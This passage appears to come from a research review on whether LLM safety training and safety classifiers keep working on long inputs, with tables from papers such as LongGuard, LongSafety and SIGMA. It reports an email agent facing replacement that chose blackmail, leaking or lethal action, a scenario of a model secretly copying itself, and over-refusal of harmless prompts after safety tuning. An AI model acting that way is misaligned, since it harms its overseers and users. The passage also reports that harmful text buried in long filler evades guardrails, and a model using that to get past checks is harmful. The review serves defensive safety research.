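Pretrained models have also read long texts, so only the combination of a long text and a harmful request is new to them. This should help, though it doesn't remove every error. Liu and colleagues found that pretrained language models with around 10 billion parameters could do the flip-flop task when it was written in ordinary words, but made rare errors that became more frequent as the sequence grew.

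The content of a long context can also work against training. A long run of examples can pull a model's responses toward the pattern they set, whereas the extra bits in a longer parity string give no hint about how to behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models made more mistakes once their earlier responses contained errors. A fall in refusals could therefore come from the content of the added text rather than its length.

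Long agent work also changes the kind of task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that learns it will be replaced. A safety questionnaire states this in a sentence and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. In their mock-up of an agent's actual input, the same fact appears only as a remark about a software update, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and file listings. The agent has to work out what the remark means and isn't given a list of options.

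Agents can also behave unsafely without long contexts. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 open models on tasks with simulated tools, in runs of at most 8,000 tokens. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky, such as a request to free up disk space, where the agent should infer that it must not delete important files. All the models scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The four models Plaut studied most closely had received safety training from their developers, so length can't be the main reason for these failures.

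### A rival explanation: safe execution is harder to learn

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. An agent that has learned both on some tasks will then find it harder to work out how to do a new task safely than how to just get it done. This explanation doesn't involve length.

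Their proof concerns a standard problem in control theory. A controller keeps a system near a target by responding to its state at each step, and the task specifies which deviations are most costly. The safe controller must also perform well under the worst disturbances. The researchers compare how sharply the best controller can change when the task changes slightly, a quantity called the Lipschitz constant. A larger constant means that familiar tasks are a poorer guide to new ones. Under certain conditions,

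Lip(safe) ≥ *α*³ / ( ‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖) ) × Lip(unsafe).

Here ‖*A*‖ is how much of the state carries over to the next step, ‖*B*‖ is how strongly an action moves the system, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ is larger when actions are penalized less. The factor *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of these three quantities coincide. If *α*, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ are all 1, the safe constant is at least 17 times the unsafe one when ‖*A*‖ is 0.01, and at least 1.7 times when it is 0.1. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.25, the guaranteed ratio is only 0.67, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. In simulations, though, the estimated ratio was consistently above 1.

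Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows how much the agents' actions differed from their teacher's. Errors can be compared only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 145 |
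| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer-management agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The customer-management agent was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that learned from GPT-5.2 to create and edit records in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher also followed rules such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the agent's error rose by 57% when it learned from the safe teacher and by 7% when it learned from the unsafe one.

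Slutzky and colleagues' account is a serious alternative for agents, because their long tasks are usually also unfamiliar. An experiment could separate the two explanations by lengthening a familiar task in one condition and changing the task at a constant length in another. Length generalization predicts trouble in the first condition, while Slutzky and colleagues' account predicts it in the second. Their evidence is limited, though, because they studied only learning by imitation, their only language model was small, and an action that differs from the safe teacher's isn't necessarily unsafe.

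Plaut's results also suggest that some safe behavior carries over to new tasks. Plaut trained four models to prefer safer runs on half of the tasks, and their safety rose sharply on the other half. About 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness. But safer models were consistently less helpful, even though the training data included runs that were both safe and helpful. The behavior that carried over may have been general caution, such as asking the user before acting, which is a much simpler rule than finding the safe way to do each task.

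## Is harmful content missed because the text is longer or because it is a smaller share?

Safety classifiers miss harmful content in long texts mainly because it makes up a smaller share of what they read, although length also causes some misses. Chat models are much more reliable when a harmful request is plainly stated, even among 64,000 tokens of other text, than when they have to infer the harm. Most of their weakness at inferring harm appears even in short contexts.

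### The score gap has to grow with length

Under the formula behind the second prediction, 50 harmful tokens that each score 3 points above the filler get about 83% of the attention in a 250-token text and about 3% in a 32,000-token text.

To keep 83% of the attention in a text of *n* tokens, the harmful tokens need a score gap of

3 + ln((*n* − 50) / 200).

| Text length (tokens) | Attention with a gap of 3 | Gap needed for 83% |
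|---|---|---|
| 250 | 83% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 4.6 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 16,000 | 6% | 7.4 |
| 32,000 | 3% | 8.1 |

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 0.7 points per doubling. Short examples do little to train a model toward a gap of 8, because at 250 tokens, widening the gap from 3 to 8 only raises the attention from 83% to 99.9%.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) isolated dilution with a hand-built attention layer for the card game SET. The layer has to find two cards on the table that complete a set with a third. With its sharpness tuned for 8 cards, the layer began to make errors at 48. When the sharpness grew with the logarithm of the number of card pairs, the layer was correct on every deal up to 364 cards.

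Multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the length, which the theory of short programs assumes, also helps trained models. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), this scaling significantly improved translations of long sentences by models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that this is the right rate of growth. Too little scaling blurs the tokens together, and too much makes each token attend only to itself.

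However, the right rate depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top, as Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. This explains why earlier proposals ranged from the square root of the logarithm to its square. The calculation above gives all filler tokens the same score, but a real document may contain passages that score almost as high as the harmful one, and a longer document has room for more of them.

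### Harmless filler against repeated harm

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested dilution on safety classifiers, also called guardrails, which label a user's prompt or a chat model's answer as safe or unsafe. (This is a different Chen from the one cited for *Critical attention scaling*.) The researchers surrounded labeled samples from 17 safety benchmarks with Wikipedia text, at eight total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. They first discarded any Wikipedia passage that any classifier in a set had flagged.

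A control condition replaced the filler with copies of the harmful sample, so the whole text was harmful at every length. The table shows unsafe recall (the share of harmful texts labeled unsafe), averaged over 15 classifiers.

| Condition | 256 words | 32,768 words | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Harmful sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

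Recall also fell as the harmful share of the text shrank. For user prompts, it was 73.7% when the harmful sample made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. Accuracy on harmless texts fell by only 1.3 points on average between the shortest and longest lengths. As texts got longer, the classifiers mostly became more likely to answer "safe", whatever the text contained.

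The averages hide a large spread. The next table gives unsafe recall with filler for seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
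| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 256 words, WildGuard did better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. At 4,096 words, WildGuard caught 14% of the harmful texts and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 81%. As in the parity experiments, results on short inputs didn't show which model would do better on long ones. Writing out reasons before the label didn't prevent the decline in two other classifiers. NemotronReasoning lost 63 points and GuardReasoner lost 44.

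Some of the lost recall comes from classifiers failing to follow their output format, which doesn't necessarily mean they overlooked the harm. At 32,768 words, WildGuard gave an unreadable answer 40% of the time and NemotronGuardV3 36% of the time, and the researchers counted each of these as a wrong label.

### What the control can and cannot separate

If the control measures the effect of length alone, length accounts for about a third of the loss (17.9 of 50.9 points) and dilution for the rest. This split is rough because repeating a text changes more than the share of the input it takes up.

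A 50-word sample fills 32,768 words with about 650 copies, and each copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm, which could hide part of the length effect. But ordinary safety training contains nothing like hundreds of copies of one paragraph, so the repetition may also cause errors that natural text of the same length would not. Chen and colleagues did not run a control with repeated harmless text, so they could not check whether repetition itself makes classifiers flag text as harmful. They suggest that the remaining loss comes from factors like limited context windows and unfamiliar positions.

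Even at the same length and share, recall also depends on the harmful sample's position and the filler's topic. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points higher when the sample was at the beginning or end than when it was further inside. At 256 words, the difference was 7 points. Filler on the same topic as the sample gave recall 2 to 4 points higher than unrelated filler. The softmax calculation doesn't account for either effect because it treats all filler the same, wherever it appears.

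A cleaner experiment would keep the harmful share at, say, 1% and vary only the length, using different harmful passages instead of copies. *LongGuard* doesn't include this experiment, but it does show that the decline also occurs with filler other than English Wikipedia. For six classifiers, unsafe recall fell by 41 points between 256 and 32,768 words with real chat conversations as filler, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese text.

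### What happens inside the classifiers

Chen and colleagues then measured attention in those six classifiers at the last token of the input, where the classifier produces its label. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful sample's share of that token's attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The share fell much more in the calculation, from 83% to 3%, probably because the measurement averages over every head and layer, including heads that attend mainly to the classifier's fixed instructions.

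The researchers also computed the logit margin, which is the model's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe". With filler, the margin shrank in all six classifiers and often became negative in several, changing the label to "safe". With repeated harmful text, the margin didn't shrink systematically, and attention to the harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. These results fit the dilution explanation well but don't explain why recall fell 17.9 points in the control across all 15 classifiers.

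Attention, margin and recall moved together even after controlling for length, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83. These correlations don't show that one causes the next, so the researchers intervened on harmful texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words. Each condition in the table leaves a different part of the text visible to the classifier.

| Visible text | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8% |
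| Only the harmful sample and the classifier's instructions | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler instead of the sample | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler recovered most of the loss but perhaps not all of it. The same six classifiers averaged about 79% at 256 words, though on different samples. As the last row shows, giving the classifier less text helped only when the harmful part was still there.

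At 256 words, the 5% of attention heads that attended most to the harmful sample supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. When the researchers picked the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the harmful text than to the filler and multiplied their attention to the harmful text by 8, recall rose by 6.4 points. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads barely changed recall.

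These heads largely exist before safety training. The researchers compared each classifier with its base model, the general language model it was fine-tuned from. The ranking of heads by attention to harmful text was similar in both, with rank correlations of at least 0.74. But in the longest texts, the classifiers' strongest heads gave the harmful sample 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the base models' strongest heads did.

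This supports the third prediction, that safety training can reuse a search ability the model learned elsewhere. But strengthening the attention heads did not prevent dilution. In five of the six pairs, the classifier's heads lost significantly more attention per doubling of length than the base model's heads did, although they started with more and still had more at 32,768 words.

### Reading in pieces

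If dilution is the main problem, a classifier should do better when it reads a long text in short pieces and labels the whole text unsafe if it flags any piece. Chen and colleagues found that, for texts of 32,768 words, doing this with 256-word pieces raised the six classifiers' average F1 score for unsafe texts from 40 to 78. F1 combines recall with the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

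Checking a text in pieces causes more false alarms. With 256-word pieces, the classifiers wrongly flagged 14% of harmless texts that were one piece long and 45% of those that were 128 pieces long. That increase is about what we would expect if each extra piece had a 0.4% chance of setting off a false alarm. With 64-word pieces, they flagged 75% of the longest harmless texts. The rate could be higher on real documents, because the researchers had already removed filler that looked unsafe to a classifier.

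Sharpening the attention of the selected heads takes less computation and caused fewer false alarms overall, but the best setting raised the score at 32,768 words to only 56.

### Evidence that length matters by itself

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found a clearer length effect in a guardrail that needs no training. The guardrail compares a language model's internal state after processing a text with its states after processing 50 harmless and 50 harmful examples, and scores the text by its closest matches. The paper measures success as the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

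With reference examples of up to 256 tokens, the probability was 0.74 on texts of similar length and 0.55 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Dilution by harmless filler can't be the main reason for the drop, because the harmful signal was present throughout the long texts. Another text encoder distinguished harmful from harmless texts about equally well from their first, middle or last 256 tokens.

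Switching to reference examples longer than 512 tokens raised the probability on long texts from 0.55 to 0.72. Ronchetti attributes the original failure partly to drift in the model's internal state as a text grows, which makes short examples poor references for long texts. Checking the state every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised the probability further, to 0.83, apparently because a single final state also loses some detail about what a long text contains.

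Length effects appear outside safety as well. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in ordinary problems. They then hid the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters still fell by about 20 points on school mathematics, from 86% without filler, and by 21 points on general knowledge, from 63%. The hidden filler could not dilute the facts, and the lengths were well within the model's 128,000-token window.

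When the filler was whitespace and the facts came right before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%. The commercial models in the study, including GPT-4o, generally lost much less accuracy. These tasks require the model to calculate or recall something after finding the facts, so they may be more sensitive to length than recognizing a harmful paragraph is.

### Chat models looking for harmful sentences

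The classifiers in *LongGuard* give each text one label and were trained almost entirely on short text. A chat model has usually been trained on many tasks at long lengths, which may help it detect harmful content. But it can detect the content and still fail to refuse, so classifier results don't directly predict its refusal rates.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of up to 200 social media posts and comments and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, both recall and precision fell, as the second prediction implies.

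The fall in precision is weaker evidence, because adding harmless sentences creates more chances for false alarms even if the model judges each sentence as well as before. Recall may also have fallen partly because the model became less likely to flag sentences overall. On the hate speech data, Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences when it judged them one at a time, although only 38% were harmful. When it read lists, it estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately but often picked the wrong ones.

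The models found explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm, which fits the idea that blatant content has a larger score gap. But the comparison used only 1,500-token prompts with a quarter of the text harmful, so it did not test the prediction that models begin to miss subtle content at shorter lengths than blatant content.

### Harm that a model has to infer

Combining information from a text is a harder test than spotting one sentence in it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared how 15 models responded to the same harmful aims when a text stated them outright and when the model had to infer them. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for the full set of models and for six of them, with no added text and with contexts of 64,000 tokens. Figures for inferred aims are averaged over three levels of difficulty.

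| Model | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 92 | 36 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |

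The average loss over 64,000 tokens was 5 points for stated aims and 13 for inferred ones, which fits the first prediction. But the largest difference, 45 points, was present before any text was added. Added length made an existing weakness worse in most models, most of all in GPT-oss-120b, though Qwen3-next became safer.

The 95% for stated aims doesn't contradict the collapse of the classifiers, because the tasks differ. In the stated-aims task, the answer depends on the harmful text, so a model must find that text to answer properly. A classifier has to notice harmful text that nothing else in the input points to. The percentages also count any response that doesn't fully carry out the harmful aim as safe, including a confused or incomplete answer, so they overstate how often the models refused.

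Failure to put the information together doesn't explain GPT-oss-20b's unsafe responses. At the hardest level with 64,000 tokens, it worked out the aim of equivalent harmless tasks 100% of the time, but only 40% of its responses to harmful aims were safe. Getting better at searching and combining long texts would therefore not be enough to make this model refuse.

More reasoning before the answer helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 12% of inferred aims with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. At 16,000 tokens, the share of cases in which GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning combined the information but failed to recognize the harm fell from 73% at low effort to 13% at high effort. Writing out steps may let the model judge an aim it has just spelled out, much as writing out a running parity gives it a simpler problem at each step. But even at high effort,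 more than a third of GPT-oss-120b's responses were unsafe at the longest length, and the reasoning was more than twice as long as at medium effort.

Safety training also helped, but it had a large downside. Fu and colleagues tested two published safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, made with the SafePATH and STAR-1 methods.

| Version | Safe responses, stated aims | Safe responses, inferred aims | Harmless prompts refused |
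|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

STAR-1 caused almost as many needless refusals as SafePATH but improved safety less than half as much on prompts whose aims must be inferred. Part of SafePATH's gain may come from general caution, since a model that refuses 41% of harmless prompts will also refuse many harmful ones without working out what they ask for. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose prompts average about 8 words, so it is unknown how often models trained this way would refuse long harmless documents.

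## Does short safety training plus long-context training make a model safe in long contexts?

Short safety examples combined with long-context training make a model safer on long inputs, but long safety examples work better. In the closest test, the short examples gave a little over 60% of the improvement from long ones when they contained the same questions, and at most 28% when they came from standard safety datasets. This partial gain fits the third prediction, that long-context training on related tasks makes a model somewhat safer on long inputs.

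### Borrowing length from a related task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested length generalization transfer on exact tasks. They trained small six-layer transformers with RoPE on a main task at short lengths and on one or two related tasks at twice the length. They then tested the main task at lengths where the model had seen only the related tasks. The table gives training lengths in digits, characters or maze squares.

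| Main task | Length | Related tasks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 16 | Add without carrying; mark where the carries fall | 32 |
| Add two numbers | 16 | Subtract one number from another | 32 |
| Add two numbers | 8 | Multiply, with written steps | 16 |
| Copy a string | 16 | Find the character that followed a given fragment | 32 |
| Reverse a string and swap upper and lower case | 16 | Reverse a string; swap upper and lower case | 32 |
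| Trace a search through a maze, dead ends included | 32 | Find the shortest path | 64 |

Models trained on a main task alone failed beyond its training length. When they also trained on the related tasks, the best runs could often do the main task at the related tasks' length. For example, a model that had only added numbers of up to 16 digits could add numbers of up to about 32. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, which no task had covered.

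Training on longer inputs alone did not improve addition. In a control, the second task had the same format as addition and the longer length, but the model only had to copy the first number. Pairing copying with reversing a string also failed, which fits Veitsman and colleagues' earlier finding that forward and backward copying rely on different attention heads.

Cai and colleagues looked for shared heads by replacing the output of each of a model's 36 heads in turn with an average and recording how much accuracy each task lost. At points in training where two related tasks depended on the same heads, the main task usually came closer to matching the related task on long inputs. The unrelated pair showed no such pattern. This correlation doesn't prove that sharing heads causes the transfer, but it makes transfer plausible for detecting harm, because Chen and colleagues found in *LongGuard*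 that safety classifiers attend to harmful text largely with heads their base models already had.

The method also has limits that matter for safety training:

- **Length ratio.** Cai and colleagues tried training lengths from 4 to 256 digits for both tasks. Transfer was strongest when the related task was between half and twice as long as the main one. Doubling the longest WildJailbreak prompt gives only about 1,200 tokens, while the median *Interlock* rollout has about 74,000.
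- **Luck.** The researchers trained five models on each group of tasks, with the same data and different starting weights. Some showed transfer and others did not. Within a single run, accuracy on 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell sharply during training.

Cai and colleagues suggest that when the lengths are too far apart, the model overfits to the difference in length. The equivalent in safety training would be a model that learns to check short inputs for harm but to help with long ones without checking them.

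Pretraining may weaken the first limit. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter language model, on short addition and maze problems, starting from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints did better on longer problems, even though SmolLM could do neither task before fine-tuning. Transfer between paired tasks also occurred in this model, again except for the unrelated pair. Transfer was stronger with RoPE than with no positional encoding, the reverse of the ranking that Kazemnejad and colleagues found for tasks learned alone. This is encouraging for current models, many of which use RoPE.

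*Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* (Awasthi, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proves, under stated assumptions, that a model that does well on a main task and on certain auxiliary tasks derived from the main task's structure will generalize to longer inputs. Its experiments on sorting and reversing sequences showed large gains. Refusal has no such structure, so we would have to test whether training on ordinary long-document tasks helps refusal generalize to long contexts.

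### The LongSafety training set

The closest test comes from Huang and colleagues' *LongSafety* training set, which has roughly 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each example consists of a long context, a question about it and a safe answer.

The examples cover eight tasks. In five, the context is harmless and the difficulty lies in the question. For example, one task pairs medical exam questions with a chapter from a medical handbook, and another places 10 to 30 ordinary conversations before one that turns harmful. In two others, the researchers planted harmful statements in an unrelated text. In the last, the context is many conversations in which an assistant gives harmful answers.

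The matching test, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, five of which also appear in the training set. A question typically has four possible answers:

1. one that misunderstands the task;
2. one that misses the relevant information;
3. one that recognizes the risk but is still unsafe;
4. one that is safe and relevant.

The safe-response score is the percentage of questions for which the model chooses the fourth answer. The harm awareness score also counts the third. Random guessing would give about 25% and 50%, respectively.

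Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, truncating inputs to 32,000 tokens. Each model trained on 8,000 examples, less than half the dataset. Safe-response scores rose by 3 to 15 points in all six models, and most of the improvement came from the first 3,200 examples.

### Four safety datasets compared

For two of the models, the researchers compared four safety datasets, each mixed in equal parts with LongAlign examples of up to 32,000 tokens. LongAlign is a set of questions about long documents. Two of the safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, are standard ones with short examples. The third contains the questions and answers from the LongSafety training set without the long contexts, and the fourth is the full LongSafety training set. The table shows safe-response scores.

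| Safety data mixed with LongAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety questions without the long context | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety examples in full | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The full examples raised Llama's score by 11.3 points and Qwen's by 12.2. The stripped examples raised them by 7.2 and 7.6 points, or 64% and 62% of the full gains.

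Huang and colleagues show that short safety data plus general long-context training falls short of long safety data, but not that the combination can't produce long-context safety, as they conclude. The stripped examples, which have their long contexts removed, are short too, and they did far better than the two standard datasets. Replacing BeaverTails with the stripped examples gained 4.0 points for Llama and 8.3 for Qwen, while restoring the long contexts gained another 4.1 and 4.6, so the content of the short examples mattered about as much as the missing length for Llama and more for Qwen.

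These differences are also not very precise. With 1,000 questions, sampling the questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the table has only one training run per cell. The gains from HH-RLHF are too small to distinguish from zero.

### Is the remaining gap about length?

Removing the context removes content as well as length. For Llama, 2.5 of the 4.1 points between the stripped and full examples come from a single task, the one with a long run of harmful conversations. Llama scored 41 on it after training on the stripped examples and 66 after training on the full ones. The stripped version of this task keeps only the last conversation, so the model is never trained to answer safely after a series of bad examples. Qwen already scored 80 on this task before fine-tuning, and its gap comes mostly from questions about documents. On questions about a single document,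 for example, it scored 55.6 with the stripped examples and 63.8 with the full ones.

Some of the stripped examples also make little sense. One training task asks which crimes a text describes, and without the text, the example teaches the model to answer a question it can't answer from what it has read.

The results on short inputs are the best evidence that the contexts taught the models more than how to handle length. Huang and colleagues used the part of SALAD-Bench, a safety test with short prompts, that contains disguised harmful requests. Llama scored 5.9 before fine-tuning, 13.8 after the stripped examples and 33.7 after the full ones. Qwen went from 7.3 to 14.7 and 35.7. Practice at long lengths can't explain an advantage on short prompts. More likely, the surrounding text taught the models to recognize a harmful request among other material, much as some irrelevant text in short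 examples improved retrieval in the experiments of Zhu, Chen and colleagues. On SafetyBench, a short multiple-choice test without disguises, the stripped and full examples gave scores within about a point of each other.

### What the comparison leaves out

The study has no condition with LongAlign alone, and every mixture contains it, so part of each gain could come from ordinary long-document training. The mixtures with the two standard datasets changed scores by between −0.6 and +3.2 points, so LongAlign's own contribution is probably small unless those datasets canceled it out. Mixing LongAlign with the full LongSafety examples raised Llama's score from 50.6 to 54.5 but lowered Qwen's from 66.5 to 63.7. This comparison doesn't isolate LongAlign's effect either, because the total number of training examples was fixed and the mixture contained half as many safety examples.

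*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. It compares agents fine-tuned only on harmless tool-use data with agents that also trained on 28,705 safety rollouts.

Long-document training did not reliably improve scores on the tasks with planted harmful statements. These tasks are the closest to pure detection, so they should benefit most if the training teaches a model to search. Llama's score on them rose from 21.1 to between 28.0 and 29.5 with three of the mixtures but fell to 16.5 with HH-RLHF. Qwen's fell from 56.8 to between 40.5 and 47.6 with all four, including the one whose safety examples contained the same two tasks. The models seem to have lost some of their ability to find harmful text during fine-tuning.

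The multiple-choice format is a further problem. A model that picks the safe answer from a list might not write one itself, and the list gives it a hint that safety is the issue. The test also scores recognizing harm separately from choosing a safe answer. After training on the LongSafety examples without LongAlign, Llama chose an answer that recognized the harm 72% of the time and a safe answer only 51% of the time.

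The researchers also did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Averaged over the six models, training on the LongSafety examples added about 12 points on the five tasks that were not in the training set and only about 1 point on the five that were. Huang and colleagues interpret the gains on new tasks as generalization, and they may be right. But the safe answer in some of those tasks is a refusal, so a model that had only become more inclined to refuse would also improve. In one of their examples, a self-described security analyst asks about common hacking techniques and tools, and both models answered before training but refused afterward.

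Finally, the study did not test the models on the same questions without the long context. All six models scored between 37 and 51 before fine-tuning, although their developers had already given them safety training and long context windows. It is therefore unclear how much of that weakness comes from the length of the context and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

### Beyond the 32,000-token cutoff

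Huang and colleagues also tested the six models with inputs of up to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, two and four times the training cutoff. The table shows the increase in safe-response score, in points, from training on the LongSafety examples alone.

| Model | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 64,000 | Up to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
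| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

Five of the six models kept most or all of their safety gain at longer lengths. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose gain shrank because the original model's score rose from 43.2 to 49.3 while the trained model's score stayed near 51.

However, the columns overstate the text lengths. The test questions average 41,900 tokens, so a limit of 128,000 mostly means that the researchers cut less text. They cut from the middle, where a planted statement may sit, which could be why the original Llama model did better with the higher limits. The results show that the training kept working just past its cutoff, but they are much weaker evidence about texts that are actually 128,000 tokens long.

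Raising the length cutoff in training helped further. Llama 3.1 scored 50.6 after training on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, 51.9 with up to 64,000 and 56.9 with up to 128,000. However, the longest setting did worse on the disguised short requests, scoring 17.7 compared with 34.9 for the middle one. General ability on short tasks did not decline in any of the three, whereas in *LongPO*, ordinary fine-tuning and standard preference training on long inputs lowered scores by 10 to 20 points on most tasks.

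### Evidence from newer models

The models in this comparison date from 2024, and no later study appears to have repeated it. Developers still seem to rely on a similar combination. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that teaches Beam how to interact with users, whose training data included question answering over inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens. These examples made up 3.8% of that data, or 8.6% of its tokens, and they improved long-context ability without harming performance on short inputs. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), safety examples account for about 0.14% of the fine-tuning tokens, and the share that are 32,000 to 128,000 tokens long rounds to zero.

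Mixing ordinary long data into safety training can slightly weaken it. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a reward based on a safety classifier. Training on the standard prompts lowered the model's harmfulness score from 0.16 to 0.03. When the researchers added longer question-answering prompts, most of them harmless, the score fell only to 0.05. The paper suggests that the longer prompts made the training signal for harmfulness less stable.

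*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence for short examples. The researchers had the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 write about 14,000 single-turn dilemmas to train on, based on a document describing how it should behave. Many of the dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorized the action. The researchers then trained the model on its own best answers and tested it as an agent over many turns.

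| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, leaking or lethal action by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Harm score on harmful tool-use requests | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Score on harmless versions of those requests | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The last two rows rule out general caution as the explanation, a check missing from the LongSafety study. But *SIGMA* tests transfer from one turn to many, and agent tests with many turns can still be short in tokens.

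The kind of short training also made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model only for following the document as a whole, without criteria specific to each dilemma, its harm score rose to 26.7. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which standard training with human feedback corrected a misaligned model in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

A longer history can make an agent safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models the same 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tool-use tasks. All seven were safer after 20 tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely 6% of the time at the start of a session and 58% after 20 tasks. The added length itself doesn't explain the gain well. When the researchers replaced the task requests with random text but kept the agent's replies, the safety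 rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 24% to 26%, compared with 62% for the real history.

Developers often train models with a reward model, which judges which of two answers is better, and the reward model can also be weak at long lengths. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on questions about long texts, and the accuracy of all four fell below 50%, the rate for random guessing, at about 4,000 tokens. Extending the context window of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, either with YaRN or by fine-tuning it on long text, helped a little at long lengths but made it worse at short ones.

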